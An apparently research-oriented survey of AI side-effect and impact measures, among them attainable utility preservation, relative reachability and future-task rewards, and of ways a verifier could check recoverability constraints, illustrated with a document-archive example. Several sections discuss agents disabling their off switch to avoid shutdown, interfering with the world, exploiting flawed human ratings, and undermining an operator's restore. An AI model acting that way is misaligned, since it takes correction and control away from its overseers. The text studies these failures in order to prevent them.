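Relative reachability compares every state with every other, which is feasible only in very small worlds. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) replaced the states with a short list of goals. Its method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), penalizes an agent for changing how well it could pursue goals other than its task.

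### Goals in place of states

The designer supplies auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_N$, one for each goal. For each of them, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the discounted total reward the agent could collect by taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursuing that goal as well as possible. The penalty adds up the changes compared with doing nothing, written $\varnothing$:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \big|$$

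For each action the agent then receives

$$R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}, \qquad \text{Scale}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} Q_i(s,\varnothing)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

We use two goals in the archive example, with a discount factor of 0.9. The first gives a reward of 1 for each step with the documents in place (state H). The second gives a reward of 1 for each step with nothing left (state X), which might suit someone who needs an empty disk. The table lists the Q-values of the three actions in H.

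| Goal | wait | archive | delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| documents in place | 10 | 8.94 | 1 |
| nothing left | 8.1 | 7.31 | 9 |
| **penalty divided by scale** | 0 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

Archiving slightly hinders the second goal too, because the agent has to restore the documents before it can delete them. Deleting helps with the second goal, and AUP adds that gain to the penalty.

The penalty counts gains as well as losses so that it applies when an agent disables its off switch. Suppose people will shut the agent down unless it disables the switch. An agent that is off can't achieve anything, so disabling the switch raises its Q-values for almost every goal. A penalty for losses alone would not count these increases.

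However, comparing single steps measures very little of the gain. Suppose the only goal gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent is on, and the discount factor is 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch one step later. The penalty is therefore only 1, although the agent would lose 250 if it were shut down. Inaction rollouts fix this if they are long enough to include the shutdown.

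The goals can be random, Turner and colleagues reason, because many goals depend on the same things, even though designers don't know the correct reward function. Breaking a vase, for example, hinders every goal that involves the vase. They tested this in five small gridworlds, with 30 random reward functions that gave each state a value between 0 and 1. An agent passed if it got the best possible outcome without wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt or blocking a pallet on its way to someone.

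The full version passed all five tests. A version that penalized only losses disabled the off switch, and so did one without rollouts. Relative reachability, with inaction from the start as its baseline, failed the off-switch and vase tests. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five if it used their baseline and penalized gains as well as losses. The improvement therefore seems to come more from those two choices than from the random goals, whose main advantage is that they need far less computation.

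### The SafeLife test

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much larger test and cautioned that impact measures needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) continued this research in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many live neighbours it has. The agent earns rewards for building grey patterns or removing red ones. Green patterns don't affect its reward, and the measure of side effects is how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent.

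Learning Q-values for many random goals would have taken far too long with billions of states, so the researchers used one goal. The agent explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning to pursue that reward, then 3.9 million steps training on the task with the penalty. The table compares this agent with one that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

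| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| build patterns, easy version | 28% | higher |
| build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| remove patterns | about 75% | about the same |

These figures are averages from the environments where the agents trained. In a second set of runs on the first task, just over half of the side effects remained under the same settings. A cruder penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state prevented more side effects in two of the tasks, but agents trained with it usually earned no reward when new cells appeared at random. Surprisingly, using four or eight auxiliary goals made the results worse, and Turner and colleagues did not determine why.

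None of this gives a verifier much to work with. An average of 39% puts no limit on what the agent does in any one run, and nobody can audit a goal that consists of one unexplained number. But the paper also proves a result that a verifier can use. If an agent can get from $s$ to $s'$ and back with certainty, in at most $k$ steps each way, then for *every* reward function with values between 0 and 1, the best attainable totals $V$ in the two states differ by at most

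$$\frac{1-\gamma^{k}}{1-\gamma}$$

The same reasoning covers returns that can fail. If the agent can get back from $s'$ to $s$ within $k$ steps with probability $p$, then for every reward function that is never negative

$$V(s') \ge p\,\gamma^{k}\, V(s)$$

After archiving, $p = 0.98$ and $k = 1$, so at a discount factor of 0.9 the agent keeps at least 88.2% of what it could have achieved for any such goal, including goals nobody thought of. Proving that a return is fast and likely therefore limits the loss for all such goals, which testing a random sample of goals cannot do.

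### Preparing for an unknown next task

Krakovna and colleagues started in 2020 from a reason why side effects matter, which is that people may want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same place. They reward the agent for its ability to complete a task drawn at random:

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\; \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big]$$

Task $i$ is to reach a particular goal state, $F(i)$ is the probability of drawing that task, and $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the best policy needs to complete it from $s$. The factor $D(s)$ is 1 when the current task ends and $1-\gamma$ before that, because $\gamma$ is interpreted as the probability that the current task continues for another step. If the only possible next task is to return to the starting state, the formula becomes a reward for reversibility.

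On its own, this reward gives an agent an incentive to interfere. If the world by default moves from state $x_0$ to state $x_1$ and can't go back, an agent that holds it in $x_0$ keeps both states reachable. At a discount factor of 0.9, the agent gains by holding it there whenever a task that needs $x_0$ is more than a tenth as likely as one that needs $x_1$.

The remedy is a filter. Alongside the agent, the method simulates a reference agent that has followed the baseline policy, such as doing nothing, since the start. Both then attempt the same future task, and the agent earns the reward only once both have completed it. If the reference agent is in state $s'$, the value of task $i$ becomes

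$$\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\,N_i(s'))}\big]$$

A task that would have become impossible by default now earns nothing, whatever the agent does.

In a deterministic world, this provably removes interference. The larger of the two step counts is at least the reference agent's count, so the agent can never earn more than the reference agent would. It earns exactly that much by following the baseline policy, so no policy beats the baseline when the agent has no task.

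In gridworld tests, an agent with the filter and exact calculations avoided interference and side effects wherever those calculations were feasible. Krakovna and colleagues chose the highest $\beta$ at which the agent could still complete its task, so they didn't need a hidden performance score to tune it. In the largest world, with three boxes and three coins, the exact method ran out of memory. An agent using a neural-network approximation caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no auxiliary reward.

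### Chance breaks the proof

When the world involves chance, the agent and the reference agent have separate luck. Suppose the archive starts in state C, with one backup, and the default is to leave it alone. After 100 steps the backup has survived with probability 0.366. If the next task is to have the documents in place, and we ignore discounting, an agent that also waited completes it together with the reference agent with probability

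$$(0.366 \times 0.98)^2 \approx 0.129$$

because two separate backups have to survive and two restorations have to succeed. An agent that restores the documents at once raises this to $0.98 \times 0.366 \times 0.98 \approx 0.352$. So it has a reason to depart from the baseline even without a task, which is the definition of interference.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving both agents the same chance events. If a backup fails for one agent, it then fails for the other too. Waiting scores 0.359, and no policy can do better. Lindner and colleagues favour comparing averages, which Krakovna and colleagues reject. In the Krakovna example, a person walks into the room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. If an agent always stopped the person but broke the vase itself in 10% of runs, the average would not change.

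They don't know how to implement shared chance events outside a simulation. A verifier already works with a model, but an MDP isn't enough, since it gives only the probability of each next state. To work out what would have happened otherwise, the verifier needs a function

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, u_t)$$

where $u_t$ stands for the chance events at step $t$. Two such functions can agree on every probability and still disagree about whether this particular backup would have failed anyway.

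### One formula for all three

Krakovna and colleagues showed that relative reachability and AUP are both *value-difference measures*:

$$d(s;s') = \sum_x w_x\, f\big(V_x(s') - V_x(s)\big)$$

Here $s'$ is the baseline state, $V_x$ is the value of a state for some purpose $x$, $w_x$ is a weight, and $f$ determines how differences count. Naiff and Goel point out that in deterministic worlds the future-task measure is equivalent to relative reachability, so it fits the formula there.

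| Measure | Purposes $x$ | Value of a state | Weights | Differences that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| relative reachability | all states | reachability of $x$ | equal | losses |
| AUP | auxiliary rewards | best discounted total | equal, or divided by the scale | losses and gains |
| future tasks, deterministic | goal states | $\gamma^{N_x(s)}$ | $F(x)$ | losses |

When outcomes involve chance, the future-task measure no longer fits, because its value depends on how the two agents' random outcomes are related as well as on what each agent could achieve separately.

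### From a penalty to a limit

A training penalty works if it usually makes good behaviour score higher than bad, but a constraint has to give a definite answer in every state. Overman and Bayati (2026) note in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* that attainable utility preservation (AUP) doesn't guarantee any limit on how often an agent causes harm. They adjust the weight of an AUP-style penalty after each observed outcome, which bounds the long-run average harm. They acknowledge that this method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

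A threshold also needs a scale with fixed ends. AUP's ratio has no upper limit, because the scale it divides by can be close to zero when doing nothing leads to shutdown. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, keeps every auxiliary value between 0 and 1 and averages the changes, so the result does too. He also gives this term so much weight that the task reward, which has a fixed maximum, can't outweigh a violation. In the archive example, if rewards always lie between 0 and 20, any penalty weight above $20/0.98 \approx 20.4$ makes archiving beat deleting in a single step. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) puts the constraint first without using weights. The constraint determines which actions are acceptable, and the agent chooses among them according to its objective.

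Counting gains as well as losses causes a problem when the penalty is used as a limit. With the two goals above, archiving scored 0.103. Restoring the documents from C scores 0.116, because it improves the agent's prospects for both goals compared with waiting. A limit of 0.11 would therefore permit archiving the documents but not restoring them. A limit on losses alone avoids this, but the off switch then needs its own rule. Nayebi uses a separate term for keeping the switch working, which ranks above the low-impact term.

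Finally, a proof has to cover every state the agent can reach, including those it never visited in training. To show that a loss is small, a verifier needs a lower bound on what the agent can still achieve and an upper bound on what it could have achieved from the reference state. The value of any policy is a lower bound, since the best policy does at least as well. Establishing an upper bound requires showing that no policy can exceed it. Learned Q-values don't guarantee either bound because they are only estimates.

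### Losing options one per cent at a time

AUP compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. This prevents offsetting, but it also means that each comparison starts from whatever earlier actions have left. Suppose that each of 100 steps removes 1% of what remains. Every step passes a limit of 0.01, and at the end the agent has

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

of its original options. Half are gone after 69 steps. If the limit referred to 1% of the original amount, 100 permitted steps could remove everything.

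Nayebi models this kind of erosion with a "control meter", a number between 0 and 1 that rises as people lose control of the agent. Each action pushes it up by an amount the designer assigns, plus some noise. The agent may not take an action that raises the expected reading above what doing nothing would give. That rules out steady drift and leaves only the noise. He bounds the probability that the meter exceeds a level $\ell$ within $T$ steps by

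$$e^{-\ell^2/(2T)}$$

The bound is too weak to be useful because it assumes that a single step could move the meter across its whole range. For a level of $\ell = 0.5$ and 100 steps it is 0.999, and it never falls below 0.61, because $\ell$ can't exceed 1. If a verifier can prove that no step moves the meter by more than 0.01, the standard inequality behind the bound gives about 4 in a million for the same $\ell$ and number of steps.

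**A cumulative budget** limits the total loss. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) defines a *constrained MDP* as one that assigns a cost to each action and limits the accumulated cost. A budget of 0.05 would stop the erosion after five steps. But *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the usual limits are risk-neutral, meaning they apply to the expected total. An agent with a 5% chance of destroying everything would therefore stay within the budget. To enforce the limit in every run, a verifier can include the loss so far in the state. Counted in hundredths, that loss has six possible values from 0 to 0.05, so the three-state archive grows to at most 18 states.

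Repairs do not replenish the budget. Each archiving uses 0.0067 of the budget, as measured by relative reachability, so the agent could archive the documents only seven times, even if it restored them every time.

A fixed reference compares each state with one that people agreed on at the start. Small losses then add up, and repaired losses stop counting. But losses caused by others also count against the agent, as they do with the starting-state baseline. Comparing with a simulation in which the agent never acts excludes those losses, but that reference also drifts. If a neglected backup decays in the simulation, for example, the limit loosens. Offsetting is less of a problem under a constraint than under a penalty, because an agent within the limit gains nothing by moving closer to the baseline.

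**A limit on the worst-hit option** replaces the average loss with the largest loss. Suppose the folder holds 100 documents, and each option is to have a particular one. Deleting one document causes an average loss of only 0.01, but the largest loss is 1 because that option is gone completely. The table shows how many steps each rule permits if the agent deletes one document per step, or if each step lowers every document's chance of recovery by 1% of its current value.

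| Rule | Deleting one document per step | Lowering every chance by 1% per step |
|---|---|---|
| average loss per step at most 0.01 | all 100 | any number |
| total budget of 0.05 for average losses | 5 | 5 |
| average loss from a fixed reference at most 0.05 | 5 | 5 |
| worst loss per step at most 0.01 | none | any number |
| worst loss from a fixed reference at most 0.05 | none | 5 |

Only the last rule both protects each document and stops the gradual erosion. It is strict because it forbids any action that uses up a listed option. For example, if a cook needs to use the eggs, the list can't include keeping them.

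### What survives the conversion

Under the last rule, the measure turns into a set of minimum values. For reference state $s_0$ and permitted loss $\delta$, the agent must keep

$$V_x(s) \ge V_x(s_0) - \delta \quad \text{for every listed option } x$$

If the values are return probabilities, this is the earlier recoverability requirement applied to several destinations. When outcomes are random, requiring recoverability in every reachable state would still be too strict. Restoring the archive can fail and lead to X, so the rule would forbid archiving altogether. The specification has to allow a small probability of falling below a minimum. An agent that archives once and immediately restores stays above the minimum with probability 0.98.

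Relative reachability is the easiest of these measures to turn into a constraint a verifier can check, because it already counts only losses of reachability, on a scale from 0 to 1. Checking it requires a world model with known or bounded transition probabilities and, in a large world, a short list of states rather than every state.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) can serve as a checkable constraint if designers replace its random goals with specific ones that have bounded rewards, penalize only losses in attainable utility, and protect the off switch separately. The world model then has to contain everything those goals refer to, and the verifier has to bound the highest attainable value for each goal.

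The future-task measure adds nothing to relative reachability in a deterministic world. When events can happen by chance, the measure's filter can support a guarantee against interference only if the model also specifies which chance events would have happened regardless of what the agent did. Without the filter, the measure can still set a minimum for each task, but the agent is then held responsible for changes that other people make.

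## Which lost options should count?

A constraint that protects every listed option still leaves someone to decide what goes on the list and how much each entry matters. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation (AUP) with random goals are *value-neutral*, because they treat all states, or all goals, alike. A *value-weighted* measure gives each state $x$ a weight $w_x$ for how much people care about being able to reach it:

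$$d_w(s;s') = \sum_x w_x \max\big(R(s';x) - R(s;x),\ 0\big)$$

Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states in relative reachability and learning the weights from human feedback, since people often value some states much more than others.

### The case for counting every option alike

A neutral measure doesn't require designers to model human values, which they hoped to avoid. It also covers losses that nobody thought of, because it counts every state in the model. A weighted measure that gives unmentioned states a weight of zero doesn't count their destruction as a loss.

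Neutrality also seems to leave less to manipulate, since a developer can't set an inconvenient weight to zero and an agent can't influence the feedback from which weights are learned. Naiff and Goel warn that a model trained on human ratings of impact may learn to exploit errors in them. Krakovna and colleagues doubt that anyone can predict how well an agent will generalise from human oversight, and expect a built-in penalty to be more reliable. The best evidence for neutrality is the SafeLife experiment, in which Turner and colleagues prevented many side effects by preserving the agent's ability to pursue a single randomly generated goal.

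### The count depends on how the model divides the world

The main objection to treating all states alike is that things count for more when the modeller divides them into more states. In the archive example, deletion makes two of the three states unreachable, so the penalty is 2/3. Suppose a more detailed model divides X, where nothing is left, into eight states according to what has since filled the empty disk space, and the agent can move freely between them. Deletion now makes two of ten states unreachable, so the penalty falls to 2/10, though nothing in the world has changed. With 38 versions of X, the penalty would be 2/40, which is within a limit of 0.05.

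Random goals have the same problem. Suppose each state has a random reward between 0 and 1, and the agent settles in the best state where it can stay for good. From H it can choose between H and X, and the better of two random rewards is 2/3 on average. After deletion only X remains, with an average of 1/2, so the loss is 0.167. With eight versions of X, the average is 9/10 before deletion and 8/9 after, so the loss is only 0.011.

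How a model divides the world into states can also change which of two losses counts as worse. If a model of a room with an irreplaceable painting and a lamp records only whether each is intact, it has four states, and destroying either object makes half of them unreachable. If it also records 100 brightness levels for the working lamp, it has 202 states. Breaking the lamp then makes about 99% of them unreachable, while destroying the painting still makes half unreachable.

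A neutral measure can therefore be manipulated through the list of states. A developer who wants deletion to pass only has to describe what remains afterward in more detail. Merging states that behave alike, as bisimulation does, doesn't solve this problem, because bisimulation needs rewards or labels to determine which differences between states matter. Without them, it would merge the whole model into one state.

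Weights remove the dependence on how X is divided. With weights of 0.9 for H, 0.1 for C and 0 for X, deletion costs

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 1 = 1.0$$

and archiving costs $0.9 \times 0.02 = 0.018$. Dividing X into eight states changes neither figure. If X had a positive weight, its eight versions could share it, and the total would stay the same. But a weight of 0 for X is a judgement too. An agent that made the documents impossible to erase would incur no penalty, even if somebody had a legal right to have them erased.

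### Asking which features may change

The most direct source of weights is the person the agent works for. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes each state by features, such as whether a door is open or a carpet is clean. The agent knows that it may change some features (*free*) and must not change others (*locked*). It treats the rest (*unknown*) as locked until the user says otherwise. Damage that nobody mentioned is therefore forbidden by default, whereas a weighted list would allow it.

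Asking about every unknown feature would exhaust the user, so the agent first works out which answers could matter. In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch, and its possible routes would dirty a carpet, move one of two boxes or open a door. A third box and another door are irrelevant, because the robot's best plan never changes them, whatever the user answers.

If the agent may ask only once, about at most $k$ features, it chooses the question with the smallest *maximum regret*:

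$$\text{MR}(q) = \max_{q',\,c}\ \big[u(q',c) - u(q,c)\big]$$

Here $u(q,c)$ is what the agent can safely achieve after asking question $q$ if the features in $c$ are in fact free, and $q'$ is any other question of the same size. Suppose an agent needs disk space and may ask about only one thing. Compressing the documents would save 10 GB and deleting thumbnails would save 6 GB. If the agent asks about compression, it misses at most 6 GB, when only the thumbnails are free. If it asks about the thumbnails, it could miss 10 GB, so it should ask about compression.

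Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 trials in a 6-by-6 grid with ten randomly placed carpets. Their algorithm always found a question with the smallest maximum regret and was much faster than checking every possible question. Its advantage over a simpler greedy method was largest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets.

The paper also considers *revertible* features, which the agent may change if it changes them back by the end. The greedy method used both parts of a two-part question to ask about one door: whether it was locked, meaning the agent may not change it, and whether it was revertible. The minimax method asked whether the door and the carpet were locked. Closing the door takes only one extra step, so permission to leave it open gains the agent little.

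This approach suits a verifier, which only has to check that the agent never enters a state where a locked or unknown feature has changed. A badly chosen question makes the agent less useful but no less safe. In a follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang and colleagues look for the fewest questions needed to find a safe policy or prove that none exists.

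The answers can still be wrong. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) notes that feedback is hard to collect, may be biased or late, and may use concepts that don't match the agent's. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes a supervisor who confuses two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. No reward function that she would accept as correct makes the agent press the right switch. The paper proposes that the agent infer which states she expects it to reach or avoid, because those expectations still apply when her beliefs about the switches are wrong. The same problem can affect questions about side effects. A user who wrongly believes that a second backup exists may agree to "delete the folder" but would not agree to "lose the documents".

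### Reading preferences from the state of the world

People may not need to answer questions if their past behaviour has already left evidence. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) notes that a chore is a request to change a house, but most possible changes are undesirable. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) argues that people forget to state many preferences because their surroundings already satisfy them. People have already arranged the place where they live to suit themselves before an agent starts work there. The agent can therefore infer what they must have wanted from how the place looks, and use this to add a reward for certain features.

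A small calculation shows when this works. An agent finds an intact vase in a busy hallway and at first thinks it equally likely that the residents care about it or not. Suppose the vase would still be intact with probability 0.9 if they cared, because they would have walked around it, and with probability 0.1 if they didn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that they care is now

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9$$

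Documents in a folder are different because, if nobody touches them, they stay there whether or not anybody wants them. If the probability of finding them in place is 0.99 either way, finding them there leaves the agent's estimate that somebody wants them at 0.5. The method can detect preferences that people had to work to satisfy, but not the value of things that survive without effort, such as most files on a disk.

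The agent also has to assume something about how rationally people behave. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that nobody can learn both a person's preferences and their degree of rationality from observation without assumptions about what is good for that person. For example, a folder of old drafts could belong to an author who values them or to one who never gets round to deleting them.

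Krakovna and colleagues expect the method to cause interference where other people are active, because it uses the starting state as its baseline. That baseline also caused interference in the sushi example.

### Preserving what other people can do

Relative reachability also measures only what the agent could reach, and others may not be able to reach the same states. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a tall robot that puts an object on a high shelf, where the robot can still get it but shorter agents can't. Similarly, if only the agent has permission to run the restore command, the reachability of H after archiving is 0.98 for the agent and 0 for the owner of the documents.

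They therefore count the goals that an agent's plan makes impossible for others. For a list $L$ of pairs, each consisting of a goal $g$ and another agent $i$ who could achieve it at the outset, a plan $\pi$ scores

$$\sum_{(g,i) \in L} w(g,i) \cdot \mathbf{1}\big[\,i \text{ can no longer achieve } g \text{ after } \pi\,\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. The weights can be probabilities. If $w(g,i)$ is the probability that agent $i$ acts next and pursues $g$, the plan with the lowest score is the one least likely to block the next agent. They can also express importance, so that people keep a choice even if they will probably never use it.

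A stricter version counts blocked *plans*. In one example, a robot truck leaks oil on every square it crosses, and animals can't enter oily squares. The three goals on the list are a tree and some wood for a beaver and a fountain for a raccoon. If the truck drives straight to its factory, it blocks all three. With a limited ability to clean up, it can leave the tree and the fountain within reach. But the raccoon must then take a different route, so only one of the animals' three original plans still works.

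Klassen and colleagues translated these criteria into ordinary planning problems with costs and tested them on ten distinct problems, plus two copies with irrelevant extra objects. The table shows total results for the ten, which together listed 52 plans and 27 goals of other agents. All weights were 1.

| What the planner minimised | Facts changed needlessly | Plans blocked | Goals blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
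| nothing beyond its usual aim | 77 | 40 | 6 |
| facts changed | 50 | 33 | 4 |
| plans blocked | not reported | 11 | not reported |
| goals blocked | not reported | not reported | 1 |

Minimising changed facts, the neutral approach, helped others only a little. In one problem it cut the number of changed facts from six to two but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left achievable. The other two approaches did much better, but they were measured on the same lists they were designed to protect. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that preserving the listed goals could make a robot disrupt unlisted ones. Their criteria also cover only what others can do immediately after the plan ends. Every form of minimisation took at least ten times as long as ordinary planning.

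Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, in *Be Considerate* (2022), bring the idea to reinforcement learning. An earlier version, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others* (2021), adds a term to the agent's reward that depends on the future returns other agents can expect. The designer has to choose how to combine those returns. If one action leaves two colleagues with returns of 10 and 0, and another leaves them with 4 each, a sum favours the first action and a minimum favours the second. (Klassen and colleagues later extended the approach to some effects on what others know or believe, in *Epistemic Side Effects* (2023).)

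### What is it worth to decide later?

Economists studied how to value irreversible losses long before anyone asked the question about AI agents. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* independently showed that a decision-maker who replaces uncertain future benefits with their expected value will destroy things too readily. Preserving something has extra value if new information may arrive in time to change the decision. Arrow and Fisher called this *quasi-option value*.

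Suppose deleting the documents frees disk space worth £3 in each of two periods. In the second period, the documents will be worth £20 with probability 0.25 and nothing otherwise. Nobody knows yet which it will be.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| delete now | £3 + £3 = £6 |
| keep for both periods | 0.25 × £20 = £5 |
| keep now, then delete if the documents prove worthless | 0.25 × £20 + 0.75 × £3 = £7.25 |

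The third choice is best, provided the owner learns what the documents are worth before the second period. Someone who compares only the first two choices will delete them. The quasi-option value is the amount the owner gains from this information after keeping the documents, which is £7.25 − £5 = £2.25. Subtracting it from deletion's apparent advantage of £1 gives −£1.25, so deletion is a mistake, even if the owner doesn't mind risk.

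Archiving is better still, with a total of about £10.17, because it frees the space in the first period and the owner can restore the documents with probability 0.98 if they turn out to be valuable.

Reachability gives an option the same weight whether or not anyone will learn something that makes them want it. Quasi-option value is zero if no information will arrive, or if the information would not change the decision. It is therefore a more sensible guide to which options to keep, but it is harder to compute because it requires probabilities for what people will want and values in the same units as the task. Rough figures are sometimes enough for a verifier. In this example, keeping the documents is better than deleting them whenever the probability that they are valuable exceeds 3/17, or about 0.18, so an agreed range of 0.2 to 0.3 is precise enough.

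An agent that will not learn its objective until later also has a reason to keep its options open, including some that people may not want it to have.

### Can a measure be value-free, safe and useful?

Critics including Rohin Shah have argued in online debates that it is hard for an impact measure to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let an agent do useful work.

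A simple argument supports a strict version of the claim. A measure that depends only on the transitions can't distinguish a broken vase from eggs broken for an omelette, so any limit on the measure must either allow the agent to break the vase or prevent it from making the omelette.

The archive example shows how a neutral measure can be either too permissive or too strict. The *average* loss permits useful work, but it makes deletion look harmless if X is divided into enough versions. The *largest* loss over all states avoids this problem, because it is 1 for deletion and 0.02 for archiving however many versions of X there are. But if the model includes modification times, saving a file makes some earlier state permanently unreachable, so the largest loss is 1 for saving too. A system required to keep the largest loss low could then do almost no useful work.

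One reply is that the measure can stay neutral about which options matter if it is used as a penalty, because the agent then earns task reward for breaking the eggs but not for breaking the vase. This works for accidents, but it fails when destroying something valuable is the highest-reward way to do the task.

Another reply is to concede the vase example and claim only that neutral measures prevent catastrophes, which destroy so many options that a rough count will catch them. This works only if the count is roughly right. Naiff and Goel retell a thought experiment by Stuart Armstrong in which an AI calculates that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing everyone would be trivial by comparison if impact were measured by displaced mass. A measure can detect a catastrophe only if it describes the world in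 terms that matter to people. Naiff and Goel add that the description must keep working as the agent's world model becomes more detailed, a requirement that the count of states failed in the archive example.

The most convincing reply is that an impact measure needs some information about values, but much less than a complete account of them. Naiff and Goel argue that the measure has to be accurate only for low-impact actions, because the agent should avoid all the others anyway. They add that overestimating an impact makes the agent less useful but not less safe, and that people who disagree about whether an invasion is good can still agree that it is a major event. They also suggest counting an action as impactful if it is impactful to anyone. This is a sensible precaution with two people, but with millions, somebody will object to almost every action, and the agent will again be unable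 to act.

A verifier can instead check a constraint against a range of weights. If the weights on H, C and X add up to 1, the loss from deletion is $1 - w_X$ and the loss from archiving is $0.02\,w_H$, which is at most 0.02. Under a limit of 0.05, archiving always passes, and deletion passes only if X gets at least 95% of the weight. People can therefore disagree widely about what the documents are worth and still reach the same verdict. If the verdict on an action changes within the agreed range, the agent has a good reason to ask.

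## How would a verifier check recoverability against a world model?

Given an agreed world model, a set of acceptable states and a minimum probability of returning to them, a verifier must decide whether an agent keeps at least that chance of return throughout its work. In a finite MDP, the verifier computes the return probability from every state, marks the states where it meets the minimum, and bounds the probability that the agent leaves the marked states.

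### Working backwards from the acceptable states

The verifier can use the earlier reachability equation without discounting. It starts with a value of 1 for the acceptable states $G$ and 0 for all others, and then updates the others in rounds:

$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V_k(s')$$

After $k$ rounds, $V_k(s)$ is the highest probability of reaching an acceptable state within $k$ steps, so the verifier can check recoverability within a $k$-step deadline by stopping there. If there is no deadline, the verifier continues until the values converge.

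In the archive example, H is the only acceptable state. After the first round, C's value is 0.98, because restoring the documents leads to H with that probability. Later rounds don't change that value, and X stays at 0. At a threshold of 0.95, the verifier marks H and C.

Whether the agent stays in the marked states depends on what it does.

| What the agent does, starting in H | Probability of leaving the marked states |
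|---|---|
| archive, restore at once, then leave the documents alone | 0.02 |
| archive, then wait 10 steps | 0.096 |
| archive, then wait forever | 1 |
| delete | 1 |

Waiting forever fails even though C is marked, so the specification needs a horizon (the number of steps over which it applies) and a second threshold for the probability of leaving. If that threshold is 0.05, the agent may wait five steps in C but not six. An agent that restores the documents and then leaves them alone needs no horizon, because its total risk stays at 0.02.

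The two thresholds separate risks that an average return probability, as in δ-safety, would combine. Suppose one plan always leads to a state with a return probability of 0.95. Another leads to a state from which return is certain in 95% of runs, and to one from which it is impossible in the other 5%. Both plans average 0.95, but only the second leaves the marked states. If an agent leaves the marked states with probability at most 0.05, an operator who recalls it at any time within the horizon gets back to an acceptable state with probability at least $0.95 \times 0.95 \approx 0.90$.

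The last stage is simple if the verifier can analyse the agent's policy. If the policy is a large neural network, the verifier can look for the worst possible policy instead. In the archive example, that policy deletes everything, so the check fails. If a filter blocks deletion, the worst policy over 10 steps archives and restores the documents five times, and leaves the marked states with probability 0.096. This is an upper bound for any agent behind the filter, and the verifier can establish it without examining the agent.

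### Some way back, whatever the agent does

The order of the property's two quantifiers matters. *For everything* the agent may do before the recall, *some* return policy must work well enough afterwards.

PCTL, the probabilistic version of CTL, makes this easy to get wrong. Hartmanns (2021), in *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic*, explains that it replaces CTL's separate symbols for "on all paths" and "there is a path" with a single operator P, which refers to the probability of an event under *all* policies. An obvious way to write the specification for a horizon of 10 steps is

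$$\mathbf{P}_{\ge 0.95}\big[\mathbf{G}^{\le 10}\ \mathbf{P}_{\ge 0.95}(\mathbf{F}\ \textit{home})\big]$$

The inner part requires the agent to get home with probability 0.95 whatever policy it follows, including waiting in C until the backup fails. Only H meets this condition, so archiving leaves the marked states with probability 1. The formula therefore requires that the agent *will* return, although the aim was only to require that it *can*.

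A double negative fixes this:

$$\neg\,\mathbf{P}_{<0.95}(\mathbf{F}\ \textit{home})$$

This means that at least one policy has a return probability of at least 0.95. With this as the inner part, both H and C qualify.

Logics for games make the choices clearer because they name who is choosing. *Equilibria-based Probabilistic Model Checking for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2018) uses one called rPATL, in which the formula

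$$\langle\!\langle \textit{operator} \rangle\!\rangle\, \mathbf{P}_{\ge 0.95}[\mathbf{F}\ \textit{home}]$$

means that the operator has a strategy that gets home with probability at least 0.95 regardless of what everyone else does. This is a stronger requirement than the double negative, because the agent may still be active during the return. If it can delete the backup before the operator's restore command runs, the operator's guaranteed return probability from C is 0, not 0.98.

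### Who carries out the return

The value of 0.98 for C assumes that somebody follows the best return policy. If that is the agent's job, the check relies on the agent's cooperation when people want to stop it.

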